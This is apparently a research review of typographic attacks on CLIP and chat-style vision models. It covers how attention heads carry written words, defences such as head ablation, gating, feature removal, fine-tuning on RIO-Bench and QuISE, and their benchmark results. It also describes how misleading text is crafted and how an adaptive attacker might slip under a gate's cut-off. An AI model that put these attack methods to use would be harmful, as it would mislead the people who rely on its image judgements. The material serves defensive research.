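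Clarity measures similarity with CLIP's embeddings, which also respond to words. CLIP may therefore treat pictures that contain the same word as similar, which can make a text feature look coherent. Clarity's correlation with the measured effect fell from 0.611 to 0.166 in ViT-B/16 and from 0.280 to zero in ViT-H/14 when the pictures contained only five different words. The starting figures are lower than those in the table because the team used fewer pictures. When the team measured similarity with DINOv2 instead, an encoder trained without captions, the correlations for the same pictures were 0.592 and 0.284.

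Text attribution seems to detect the look of writing rather than real words. Replacing the words with scrambled characters left the ranking of heads almost unchanged in ViT-B/16 (correlation 0.978) and similar in ViT-H/14 (0.794). Scores based on borders without any characters had little relation to the heads' effects in ViT-H/14, but in ViT-B/16 they predicted those effects about as well as scores based on real words. Some of ViT-B/16's "text" heads may therefore respond to anything at the edge of a picture.

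The scores can also find heads that text labels miss. In the ViT-L model, *Label-Free Localization* shows two features for writing in head 13 of layer 23. If both teams number the heads the same way, the top five TextSpan descriptions for this head include "Photo taken in a museum" and "Surreal digital collage". None of the five mentions letters, although one mentions magazine clippings.

### Before the word reaches the class token

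These experiments follow a word from the point where a head moves it to the class token, so they don't explain how the encoder recognises the letters. Earlier heads could combine information from the patches that a word spans, or the late heads could move fragments of the word to the class token, where later blocks assemble them. The word probe's results would fit either account, because the probe detects the word only once it is in the class token.

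Training the same probe on the patches at each layer would help distinguish the two. If the probe could identify the whole word from a single patch in the middle of it several layers before it could do so from the class token, the earlier heads must have combined the letters. Switching off attention between the word's patches would then show whether this step is necessary.

It is also unclear where a word's meaning enters. In Wang and Ma's study, meaning became distinct only in the final block, well after the word probe started to succeed. These results could mean that the class token first receives the word's identity and later layers add its meaning, but the two studies measured different things.

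The experiments also don't show how much information about the writing remains in the patches. *Dyslexify* changes only what the selected heads add to the class token, not what they add to the patches. It warns that systems such as LLaVA also use the patch vectors, so the word can still reach the language model even when it no longer affects CLIP's own classification.

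## Switching off the heads that read

Once researchers know which attention heads carry information about a written word to the class token, they can switch those heads off. This needs no further training of CLIP and, unlike Defense-Prefix, reduces the word's effect on the image embedding. Deciding how many heads to switch off is the hard part, because a head that carries information about words may carry other useful information.

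### Removing heads one at a time

*Dyslexify* ranks the heads by how much of the class token's attention to the patches falls on writing. It then works down the list, using pictures from ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and copies of them with a wrong class name printed on top. At each head, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Switch off the head, along with any chosen earlier, and measure accuracy on both sets of pictures.
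2. If accuracy on the pictures with misleading words has not improved, switch the head back on and go to the next one.
3. If it has improved but clean accuracy is now at least 1 point below the original model's, switch the head back on and stop.
4. Otherwise, leave the head off and go to the next one.

The search also stops after ten skipped heads in a row.

Suppose a model's accuracy starts at 75.0% on clean pictures and 47.0% on pictures with misleading words. Switching off the first head gives 74.9% and 52.0%, so it stays off. Switching off the second as well gives 74.8% and 51.8%, which is worse on both, so the algorithm leaves that head on. Switching off the third instead gives 74.6% and 55.0%, so it stays off too. Switching off the fourth gives 73.9% and 57.0%, which lowers accuracy on clean pictures too much, so the search ends with only the first and third heads off.

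This search is simple but may miss good combinations of heads. It never revisits a head, and it stops at the first one that hurts performance too much when switched off, even if heads later in the list would do less harm.

The search removed 8 heads from ViT-B and between 24 and 29 from each of four larger OpenCLIP models. The team reports the largest share as 10.1%, for 29 of 288 heads in ViT-L. But ViT-L has 384 heads (24 layers of 16), so the share is 7.6%. The team seems to have counted 12 heads per layer for every model, which is right only for ViT-B.

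### How much accuracy comes back

The table shows object accuracy after the heads are off, with the gain over the original model in brackets:

| Model | RTA-100 | *Disentangling* | PAINT | ImageNet-100, printed words | Change on clean ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 68.3% (+12.0) | 85.0% (+31.1) | 72.7% (+14.6) | 66.8% (+19.9) | +0.6 |
| ViT-L | 71.0% (+16.6) | 60.6% (+10.0) | 76.4% (+14.6) | 72.2% (+20.3) | −0.2 |
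| ViT-H | 68.3% (+15.2) | 72.2% (+26.7) | 70.9% (+21.8) | 75.3% (+21.3) | −0.3 |
| ViT-G | 62.0% (+12.0) | 67.2% (+9.4) | 71.8% (+16.4) | 68.8% (+22.1) | −0.7 |
| ViT-bigG | 72.9% (+11.9) | 68.3% (+20.0) | 69.1% (+21.8) | 78.6% (+16.7) | −0.3 |

The gains on RTA-100 are fairly even across models. On the *Disentangling* photographs they range from 9 to 31 points, which is not surprising because that set has only eight misleading words.

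Switching off the heads chosen on ImageNet-100 also helps with other kinds of pictures. With misleading words printed on photographs of food, accuracy rose by 20 to 29 points. On aircraft it rose by only 3 to 16 points, and ViT-G still scored 27.7% with misleading words, compared with 44.1% without them. Aircraft types look alike, so even a weak remaining influence from a word may change the answer. The 1-point limit on accuracy lost on clean pictures applies only to ImageNet-100, and ViT-L lost 1.2 points on clean pictures of food and 1.7 on aircraft.

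A much simpler defence did better than Dyslexify on printed words. The team ran a text detector on each picture and heavily blurred any text it found. On ImageNet-100 with printed words, this raised average accuracy over the five models from 52.3% to 76.8%, compared with 72.4% for Dyslexify, and clean accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 points. Blurring requires running a detector on every picture, whereas a model with heads switched off needs no extra computation. The team did not test blurring on the photographs with handwritten notes, which a detector might miss more often.

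### Misleading words on skin lesions

*Dyslexify* also tests WhyLesionCLIP, a version of ViT-L for classifying skin lesions. Adding a word to the image could make the model label a malignant lesion as benign.

| Dataset | Clean | Clean, with Dyslexify | Misleading words | Misleading words, with Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.8% | 77.5% | 55.2% | 70.9% |
| Melanoma | 84.1% | 84.4% | 62.1% | 81.4% |
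| HAM10k | 35.7% | 40.2% | 19.5% | 24.4% |
| BCN20k | 32.0% | 32.5% | 19.7% | 26.5% |

Misleading words lowered scores by 22 to 23 points on the first two datasets. Dyslexify recovered 19 of the 22 points lost on the Melanoma set, but only 5 of the 16 lost on HAM10k, where the model chooses among seven diagnoses. The team chose the heads using ISIC2019, which includes pictures from HAM10k and BCN20k, so these tests are not fully independent. They do show that a specialised medical model still has the weakness, and that the same method can reduce it.

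### What the model can no longer read

To measure the loss of reading, the team used the cropped words of IIIT5K and asked each model to pick the right word from a short list:

| Model | Original | With Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.5% | 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 63.5% | 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 65.1% | 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 74.8% | 54.5% |

Each list has 50 words, so guessing would score 2%, and even ViT-B can still read to some extent. With longer lists, the models lost between 9 and 20 points. The team concludes that these models are unsuitable for tasks that depend on reading.

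How much reading accuracy a model loses is a poor predictor of how much protection it gains. ViT-B lost more than half of its reading accuracy and ViT-H only about a fifth, yet ViT-H gained more on RTA-100 and PAINT. This is possible because a misleading word can remain in the embedding as long as it counts for less than the object.

### Choosing heads without class labels

Dyslexify requires labelled pictures and a new test of the model for each candidate head. In July 2026, Liu and colleagues published a method that requires neither. It picks the heads whose text attribution, measured with random directions, is at least one standard deviation above their layer's average, and stops them from carrying anything from the patches to the class token.

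Scoring the heads takes 8 to 46 seconds on one graphics processor, depending on the model. Switching them off raised object accuracy on RTA-100 from 55.1% to 71.7%, averaged over five OpenCLIP models, and lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 images by about half a percentage point. The models still named the written word on 17% of the RTA-100 photographs, down from 38%.

The exact cut-off matters little unless it is very strict, as these results for ViT-H/14 show:

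| Cut-off, in standard deviations | Heads switched off | RTA-100 | Clean ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 53.4% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 4 | 66.5% | 83.9% |
| 1 | 15 | 76.3% | 83.3% |
| 0.5 | 24 | 75.9% | 83.2% |

Four heads account for more than half of the improvement, with no loss of clean accuracy.

The same team's November paper, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, replaces the random directions with features learned separately for each head. It chooses heads either by text attribution, which needs pictures with added text, or by clarity, which doesn't. Heads that respond to writing tend to have low clarity, so the team switches off heads whose clarity is more than one standard deviation below their layer's average. Choosing heads this way requires no class labels or examples of misleading text, but training the features requires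 a large collection of ordinary pictures.

Switching off *any* late heads might weaken the influence of words, so the team also tested 20 random sets of the same size in each model. On ImageNet pictures with misleading text added by an image-editing model, the random sets changed accuracy by an average of −5 to +8 points, depending on the model, while the sets chosen by clarity raised it by 13 to 23 points. The random sets also lowered clean accuracy by an average of 4 to 12 points. The choice of heads therefore matters a lot, although in ViT-bigG the best random set raised accuracy by 12.6 points, almost as much as the clarity set's 12.8.

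### Silencing a head only when it is active

Most ordinary pictures contain no misleading words, so it seems wasteful to silence the same heads every time. The November paper therefore adds a gate. For each chosen head, the team measures the length $\varphi$ of the vector that the head adds to the class token. Over a set of clean pictures this length has an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The gate silences the head for a new picture only if

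$$\frac{\varphi-\mu}{\sigma}>\theta.$$

If the average is 4, the standard deviation is 0.8 and $\theta$ is 1, a picture that produces a length of 5.2 triggers the gate, and one that produces 4.5 does not.

With heads chosen by clarity, the gate reduced the average accuracy loss on clean images from 1.0 to 0.2 points. Most of that reduction came from ViT-bigG, where the loss fell from 3.3 points to 0.4. But the gate also lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on RTA-100, 5.6 on the *Disentangling* photographs and 2.5 on PAINT.

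The gate can be quite easy to trigger. The team chose $\theta$ separately for each combination of the five models and two ways of selecting heads. In four of the ten cases, the best value was 0.25, the lowest they tried. If the lengths follow a normal distribution, a head exceeds that cut-off on about 40% of clean pictures.

### Removing directions instead of whole heads

Other methods remove only part of a component's output. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* suppresses features for added text in the last layer of a ViT-B/32. It selects features that are much more active with added words than without, plus others that point in similar directions. Setting these 495 features, out of 49,152, to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points.

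They compare their method with Azuma and Matsui's Defense-Prefix, which did better on the *Disentangling* photographs (83% against 79%) and scored within a point of it on RTA-100 and PAINT. The two are easy to combine because the prefix changes the labels and the features are in the image encoder. Together they reached 88% on the *Disentangling* photographs, but did no better than the stronger of the two alone on RTA-100 and PAINT.

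Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, work with the connections between components. They search for a small set of connections that is enough to reproduce the effect of a misleading word. For each component that sends information along these connections, they average the difference between its output with and without the word, which gives a direction $v$. They then change the output $h$ to

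$$h'=h-\alpha\,\max\!\left(0,\frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\right)v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The maximum ensures that the method only ever removes the word's direction and never adds to it.

In an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, this reduced the success rate of attacks with large printed words from 39.1% to 2.8%. Object accuracy rose from 34.7% to 50.0%, compared with 57.0% on clean pictures. Clean accuracy fell by 1.2 points, and by 7.2 points with text in a border around the picture. The figures are averages over 13 attack words, and the team seems to have searched for connections separately for each word. If so, the figures don't show whether connections found with one word protect against another.

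### The defences side by side

The November paper has the broadest comparison, with object accuracy averaged over five OpenCLIP models from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14:

| Defence | RTA-100 | *Disentangling* | PAINT | Change on clean ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | – |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | −0.1 |
| Dyslexify | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | −0.3 |
| Heads chosen by clarity | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | −1.0 |
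| Heads chosen by text attribution | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | −0.4 |
| Clarity, with gate | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% | −0.2 |
| Text attribution, with gate | 69.4% | 73.0% | 70.5% | −0.3 |

Every defence helps on every set, and none lowers clean accuracy by more than a point on average. Their ranking is less certain.

The largest lead in the table, on the *Disentangling* photographs, is between rows that cover different sets of pictures. The November scores for no defence and for the team's own methods all fit a set of 160 photographs, while those for Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify fit 180. The team's July scores, which average 51.3% for the same five undefended models, also all fit 180. The undefended models got 19 or 20 of the extra 20 photographs right. The set has 20 objects and eight misleading words, which makes 160 combinations, so the extra photographs probably show each object once without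 a misleading word.

This mismatch favours the older defences. If they also got the 20 easy photographs right, their averages on the other 160 would be about 64% for Defense-Prefix and 59% for Dyslexify. The clarity method's lead on this set would then be larger than in the table, although it would still be based on eight words.

Dyslexify's scores also depend on who ran it. The Dyslexify paper reports averages of 68.5% on RTA-100, 70.7% on the *Disentangling* photographs and 72.2% on PAINT. With those figures, Dyslexify has the best PAINT score in the table, and the clarity method's lead on RTA-100 shrinks from 3.8 points to 1.4. The paper's experiments used the whole ImageNet-100 training set to choose heads, which may explain part of the difference.

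Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify are also hard to rank against each other. *Dyslexify* compares them on ViT-L, where Defense-Prefix scored 22 points higher on the *Disentangling* photographs, while Dyslexify scored 9 points higher on RTA-100 and 5 points higher on PAINT.

Averages over five models obscure another reversal on ViT-L/14, where both November methods do worse than Dyslexify on RTA-100 and PAINT, and worse than Defense-Prefix on the *Disentangling* photographs. Their advantage comes mainly from the three largest models. On RTA-100, choosing heads by clarity in those models scores 7 to 9 points higher than the November rerun of Dyslexify, and 2 to 7 points higher than the figures Dyslexify's creators reported. RTA-100 has 1,000 photographs, so this is the best evidence that the newer methods choose better heads, at least in large models. PAINT is too small to settle much. For ViT-B/16,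 for example, the team's 95% interval for the clarity method's gain on PAINT runs from 1 to 16 points.

That advantage may not come from the learned features. The July method, with random directions, averaged 71.7% on RTA-100, slightly above both November methods. None of these teams has reported a comparison on SCAM's 1,162 photographs, which would be more informative because the versions with blank notes would also show how much each defence lowers accuracy when nothing is written.

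### Tuning and attackers who adapt

Several of these methods need examples of misleading text for tuning, even when they choose heads without class labels. *Label-Free Localization* set each gate's cut-off by maximising object accuracy on half of its edited ImageNet pictures, which requires knowing the right answers. It set the cut-off for text attribution using a small set of pictures with misleading text. It used none of the three sets of photographs for tuning, so its scores on them are fair tests. But a different kind of writing might require new tuning.

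A more serious gap is that nobody has tested the defences against an attacker who knows about them. *Dyslexify* calls such a test infeasible because an attacker cannot use gradients to optimise a written word, but an attacker can search without gradients. Goh and colleagues found strong attacks in 2021 by searching through class names, and an attacker could try many words, fonts, sizes and positions on a defended model and keep whatever works. A simple first test would be to report the worst result from, say, 50 versions of each picture.

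The November team acknowledges that their method silences a fixed set of heads that respond to the look of writing, so strongly warped or very faint text might get past it, as might text that acts through heads they didn't select. An attacker could also look for writing that changes the answer while keeping each head's output just below the gate's cut-off.

### The cost that clean accuracy leaves out

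The small losses of clean accuracy in the comparison are weak evidence that the models can still read, because naming the object in an ImageNet photograph rarely requires reading. Of these teams, only Dyslexify's measured how much of CLIP's reading ability its defence removes. The November team acknowledges that silencing these heads sacrifices legitimate reading but leaves measuring the loss to future work. Testing its models on IIIT5K would show whether the extra protection on RTA-100 comes from choosing heads more precisely or from removing more of the ability to read.

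The gate is unlikely to avoid this problem, because it responds to how active a head is, and a street sign that the user wants to read can activate the same heads as a misleading note.

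## What systems built on these encoders gain and lose from reading

Captioning, search and question answering can show what a system gains and loses from reading, because only some of these tasks depend on the writing in the picture.

### The trade-off in BLIP

The BLIP versions that Lin and colleagues trained on different selections of LAION pairs show both sides. The table gives fuller results, with the share of parrot captions that one would expect from the census of LAION-2B:

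| Training pictures | Parrot captions | TextVQA | TextCaps captions | TextCaps search | VQAv2 | COCO captions | COCO search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 0% | 13.7% | 41.5 | 31.8% | 71.2% | 116.2 | 50.0% |
| Random | 33% | 15.4% | 53.7 | 56.3% | 71.1% | 115.6 | 48.9% |
| Text in every picture | 61% | 19.1% | 92.1 | 70.1% | 68.9% | 108.9 | 42.9% |
| Same, at least 30% of caption words repeated | 100% | 19.3% | 96.9 | 67.3% | 67.4% | 104.9 | 37.8% |
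| Same, all caption words repeated | 100% | 18.5% | 91.3 | 61.8% | 66.2% | 101.2 | 33.6% |

TextVQA and TextCaps often require reading, while VQAv2 (questions about photographs) and COCO rarely do. The caption scores measure agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The search columns give the share of captions for which the model ranked the right photograph first.

The loss from learning to read depends on how much text the training data already contain. Switching from images without text to the ordinary web mix raised TextCaps search by 24.5 points and lowered COCO search by only 1. Switching from that mix to images that all contain text raised TextCaps search by another 14 points but lowered COCO search by 6. With still more repetition, both scores fell, reaching 60.1% on TextCaps and 26.6% on COCO in the most extreme selection, which kept pairs whose CLIP score dropped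 by at least 0.3 when the text was erased.

The choice of training pictures with text also matters. One version left out the pictures whose CLIP score rose when the text was erased, as happened with a watermark. It scored 68.6% on TextCaps search and 46.3% on COCO search, so it kept most of the gain with less than half of the loss.

The exact trade-off will differ in larger systems, but the results support Lin and colleagues' conclusion that captions repeating the words in an image help with reading tasks, and that the mix of training data needs to be chosen carefully.

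### When the writing is never evidence

Some systems, such as skin lesion classifiers and apps that identify birds or mushrooms, have no use for reading. If someone adds a word to the picture, any influence it has on the answer is an error, and switching off a few attention heads can reduce that influence without further training.

When the task is to choose between two objects, removing reading from a small encoder can make it nearly as accurate as a much larger model that reads. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, tested this defence, Dyslexify, on the SCAM photographs. It raised the object accuracy of an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 from 70.2% to 89.0% with handwritten notes and from 53.1% to 83.8% with printed ones. Qwen2.5-VL, a chat-style model with 7 billion parameters, scored 89.7% and 89.2% without a defence.

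Writing can be evidence even in tasks that don't seem to require reading. An "R" on an X-ray may indicate which side of the body is shown. A shop's photo search may need to recognise mugs whatever is printed on them, but also find the one with a particular slogan when a customer searches for it. Removing reading makes most sense when the list of possible answers is fixed and none of them depends on writing in the image.

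### When the writing is the answer

Outside such narrow uses, the argument for keeping the ability to read is that writing is part of what a picture shows. A self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians and read speed limits. If its encoder discards the digits, no later component can recover them from the encoder's output.

An encoder can also read a great deal and still be useful for recognizing objects. CLIPPO, which Lin and colleagues mention, was trained to match photographs with images of their captions. It has no separate text encoder, so one network processes both the photographs and the rendered captions, yet it performs about as well as CLIP. More recent encoders, such as SigLIP 2 and RICE, were trained in ways meant to improve reading.

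Defenders of reading can also argue that the problem is how a system uses the word it reads in an image. CLIP compares one image embedding with a list of labels and cannot take a question into account. A chat-style model receives a question, so it could in principle use the writing to answer "What does the note say?" and ignore it when asked "What is this object?"

### Chat-style models on the SCAM photographs

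Westerhoff and colleagues tested whether chat-style models do this. They showed each model a photograph, asked what entity it depicted, and offered two answers, the object and the word on the note:

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ViT-L/14, 336 pixels, without a language model | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
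| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 97.2% | 58.1% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion | 98.9% | 71.0% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

All the LLaVA models use the encoder in the first row. Used alone with ordinary CLIP scoring, that encoder favours the written word in two thirds of the photographs, but the LLaVA system with the largest language model names the object in 85% of them. The encoder's output must therefore contain enough information to identify the object in many of the photographs where the CLIP score favours the word.

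The largest LLaVA is also the best at reading, with TextVQA scores rising from 63.8% to 66.9% and 69.3% across comparable models with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters. A system can thus become both better at reading and harder to mislead, but the two don't always improve together. The 13-billion model read better than the 7-billion one but was no harder to mislead. Westerhoff and colleagues also cite a study of other attacks in which models that read better were more susceptible.

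A model's size is only a rough guide to how well it does, and training seems to matter at least as much. The 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision did worse than the 34-billion LLaVA, and the 12-billion Gemma did worse with handwriting than the 4-billion one. Lu and colleagues' more recent tests further weaken the link between size and performance. With handwritten notes, InternVL3.5 scored 78.7%, Qwen2.5-VL 89.7% and LLaVA-OneVision 92.9%, though each has only 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1-mini scored 99.1%.

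The problem remains despite these high scores. SCAM's words are unrelated to the objects, which makes them fairly easy to ignore. Lu and colleagues also used a set called SELF, for which a chat-style model wrote misleading text to suit each picture. On SELF, accuracy fell to 17.1% for Qwen2.5-VL, 11.3% for LLaVA-OneVision and 4.5% for InternVL3.5, and even GPT-4.1-mini reached only 54.8%. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

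### Why a larger language model can help

Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that a stronger language model compensates for a weak encoder. One likely reason is that the encoder in a chat-style model usually passes the language model a separate vector for each image patch, whereas CLIP gives each label a single score. ViT-L/14 produces 576 vectors for a 336×336-pixel image. The vectors for the mug's handle and the sticker remain distinct, so the language model can use either.

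The question then tells it which to use. Write the answer as

$$\text{answer}=g(v_1,\dots,v_n,q),$$

where $v_1,\dots,v_n$ are the patch vectors, $q$ is the question and $g$ is the language model. In most systems the encoder computes the vectors without access to $q$. They are identical for "What is this object?" and "What does the sticker say?", so only $g$ can treat the two questions differently. (The encoder built by Mao and colleagues, which receives the question along with the picture, is an exception.)

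If this is right, replacing the encoder alone may not help much, and one small experiment is consistent with that. Westerhoff and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 with a different ViT-L/14, from a family called CLIPA. On its own, this encoder scored 74.8% with handwritten notes, compared with 33.9% for OpenAI's. Inside LLaVA, however, the new encoder scored 45.5% and OpenAI's scored 54.7%. The version with the new encoder also did worse with blank notes (89.7% against 97.2%), so the writing lowered the scores by similar amounts, 44 points with the new encoder and 42 with the old one. The team used one small language model and did not tune the training for the new encoder, so a better-adapted version might do better.

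Gemma 3's encoder is a version of SigLIP. The large SigLIP models in the SCAM survey scored about 85% on their own, while the two smaller Gemma 3 models scored below 60%, so attaching a language model can apparently make a system easier to mislead.

Warning the model about misleading text has given mixed results. Westerhoff and colleagues added "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to their question and found almost no change. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) had reported that asking for an answer unaffected by typographic text improved LLaVA 1.5. The two studies used different pictures and wording, and a warning doesn't identify which piece of writing is misleading.

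### Switching off heads inside chat-style models

Liu and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of written words at the encoder stage. They applied their head-scoring method to seven chat-style models and tested the models on multiple-choice questions from RIO-Bench, a benchmark described below. The questions were about objects in pictures that contained misleading words.

| Model | Original | Heads switched off | Gain |
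|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | 62.95% | 63.92% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 70.11% | 71.69% | 1.58 |
| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion | 64.98% | 66.11% | 1.13 |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion | 58.24% | 58.47% | 0.23 |
| InternVL3.5, 14 billion | 53.07% | 53.08% | 0.01 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 44.35% | 46.07% | 1.73 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 48.24% | 49.78% | 1.53 |

No model gained as much as 2 points, and the two InternVL models hardly changed. On pictures without misleading words, accuracy changed by −0.3 to +0.6 points. The same approach had raised CLIP's object accuracy on RTA-100 by much more, an average of 16.6 points, though Liu and colleagues call the smaller gains substantial too.

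They don't explain the difference. One plausible reason, which *Dyslexify* warned of, is that the word can still reach the language model through the patch vectors. The language model's own attention heads can also combine letters from several patches. Liu and colleagues replaced the chosen heads' output with zero at every position, but this doesn't erase the information about the letters from earlier layers.

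Without a class token to examine, the team chose heads by what each one carried to the first patch, in the top left corner, on the theory that encoders reuse spare patches to store information about the whole picture. If a model stores that information elsewhere, the method may also pick the wrong heads.

Intervening in the language model may be more effective, since Steinberg and Gal greatly reduced Qwen3-VL's ability to read text by removing a few directions there. Testing their modified model on RIO-Bench would show whether it also resists misleading words, but the model has lost much of the reading ability that its users want.

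### Deciding from the question

*Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system should learn when to use the text in an image. Its benchmark, RIO-Bench, includes two kinds of question about the same scene, so a model cannot do well by always reading the text or always ignoring it.

The pictures come from TextVQA, which already has questions about the writing in them. The same pictures also have object labels from another dataset, Open Images, and the team used these to write questions about objects. Each of 3,166 test pictures appears both as it is and with an added word, which gives four cases:

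- an object question about the original picture
- an object question with the name of a wrong object added
- a reading question about the original picture
- a reading question with a plausible wrong answer added

For a photograph of a traffic sign, the added object name might be "fire hydrant". For reading questions, the language model Llama 3 generates the misleading answers. The software places every added word where it doesn't cover the original writing. For reading questions, it also keeps the word some distance from the text that contains the answer.

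Without any defence, all six models in the study were easy to mislead. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on multiple-choice object questions fell from 96.9% to 65.9%, and to 58.0% when the added word was closely related to the real object. The older LLaVA 1.5 with 7 billion parameters fell only to 73.7%, perhaps because it was far worse at reading and so was misled less often. The added letters are only 24 to 32 pixels high, and they become smaller still when LLaVA's encoder shrinks a large photograph to 336 pixels.

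The team then fine-tuned each model in two ways, using 16,000 examples each time. In the first, all the examples were object questions with misleading words, which teaches a model to ignore text. In the second, half of the examples were reading questions with misleading words.

| Model and training | Objects, original | Objects, misleading | Reading, original | Reading, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
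| LLaVA 1.5 (7 billion), no defence | 93.5% | 73.7% | 49.5% | 45.1% |
| – trained to ignore text | 97.6% | 98.1% | 30.3% | 22.6% |
| – trained on both | 97.4% | 97.9% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion), no defence | 96.9% | 65.9% | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| – trained to ignore text | 98.4% | 99.0% | 80.9% | 72.8% |
| – trained on both | 98.0% | 98.5% | 84.3% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-VL (8 billion), no defence | 96.1% | 72.4% | 84.0% | 78.9% |
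| – trained to ignore text | 97.9% | 98.7% | 68.5% | 60.9% |
| – trained on both | 98.1% | 98.7% | 84.1% | 85.1% |

Training only on object questions gave excellent protection but damaged reading, most severely in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, whose reading accuracy fell from 54.5% to 15.3%. Training on both object and reading questions gave almost the same protection and kept reading intact in most models. SmolVLM, the smallest, lost about 3 points on original reading questions.

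Prompting was a weaker alternative. The team had each model first describe the picture while ignoring text, then answer the question from that description. This raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on misleading object pictures to 76.1%, but lowered its reading score from 84.6% to 71.4% and doubled the time per answer.

In a further test, fine-tuning only the language model of Qwen2.5-VL raised its score on object questions with misleading words to 98.5%, as good as fine-tuning the whole model. Fine-tuning only the encoder lowered the score to 62.3%, slightly below the original. In LLaVA 1.5, fine-tuning only the encoder raised the score from 73.7% to 83.8% but lowered the reading score by 8 points. This is what one would expect if the encoder produces the same vectors whether the question is about the object or the text. It can make all writing weaker or stronger, but it can't adjust that strength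 to suit the question. The encoder-only result for Qwen is less conclusive because its reading scores didn't change by even a tenth of a point, so the training may have altered the encoder very little.

The near-perfect object scores may also overstate how well the models ignore text. In the multiple-choice questions, the added word is always one of the three wrong options, so a model can learn to read the word and rule that option out. Before training, words closely related to the object lowered scores the most. After training on both kinds of question, Qwen2.5-VL scored 99.2% with those words, compared with 98.0% with no added word. All six models trained to ignore text show the same pattern, which is what would happen if they used the added word to rule out the most tempting wrong option.

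Training also helped on the benchmark's open-ended questions, which give no options to choose from. Waseda and colleagues score those answers by how often they match a correct object, minus how often they match the added word, and Qwen2.5-VL rose from 26.0 to 53.9. But the added word was wrong in every training example, whether the question was about an object or about text, so a model could score well by learning never to trust words that look pasted onto the photograph. Adding the *correct* name to some pictures would test this. If accuracy then fell, the model would have learned to distrust added words instead of judging whether the question calls for them.

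Judging whether writing belongs in a scene may also require noticing how it looks. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reading ≠ Seeing*, tested 15 chat-style models on the font, size, style and colour of text. The models read the words almost perfectly and recognised colours well, but all of them were poor at telling font styles apart. Larger models were not reliably better, while fine-tuning on a small set of synthetic examples helped a lot, so the team blames a gap in the training data. A person can often tell a handwritten note from the brand name on a bottle at a glance, but a model that registers little of the writing's style has less information for making that distinction.

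### Editing the text and asking again

Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights. QuISE, a method Lu and colleagues published in August 2026, requires only sending pictures and questions to the model, so it also works with closed systems.

In one experiment, researchers altered the misleading words in 600 pictures. Changing the words' appearance, such as by blurring or rotating them, raised average accuracy only from 57.1% to 64.6%. Changing or removing their meaning raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% for pictures without added words. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the words with others that were relevant or irrelevant to the question and to the picture. Words irrelevant to the question did little harm, even when they described something in the picture. For example, if the question is about the colour of a cloth, "green" can mislead the model, but "window" has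 little effect.

QuISE uses this in five steps:

1. The model answers the question about the original picture.
2. The model and a text-recognition program locate the writing, and the model selects any that might affect its answer.
3. The model picks two replacements for each selected piece of text, both irrelevant to the question and the picture.
4. Other software paints these into two copies of the picture.
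5. The model answers the question again for each copy.

If $y_0$ is the first answer and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers for the copies, the final answer is

$$\hat y=\begin{cases}y_1 & \text{if } y_1 \text{ and } y_2 \text{ are valid and equal},\\ y_0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a picture shows a clock with a note reading "taxi", and the model answers "taxi" when asked what the object is. In two copies of the picture, the note is changed to a different unrelated word. Both copies should give "clock", so QuISE replaces "taxi" with "clock". If the question is what the note says, the copies should give two different answers, so QuISE keeps the original answer, "taxi", which is correct.

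The team tested it on SCAM, on SELF, and on SceneTAP, where the misleading text is designed to blend into the scene:

| Model | SCAM, handwritten | SceneTAP | SELF | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 89.7 → 98.6% | 71.9 → 89.5% | 17.1 → 63.7% | 46.8 → 78.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 92.9 → 98.7% | 72.3 → 92.7% | 11.3 → 54.2% | 43.8 → 73.3% |
| InternVL3.5 | 78.7 → 95.6% | 59.3 → 87.3% | 4.5 → 39.2% | 33.2 → 63.4% |
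| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1 → 99.7% | 86.8 → 92.4% | 54.8 → 76.7% | 72.7 → 85.8% |

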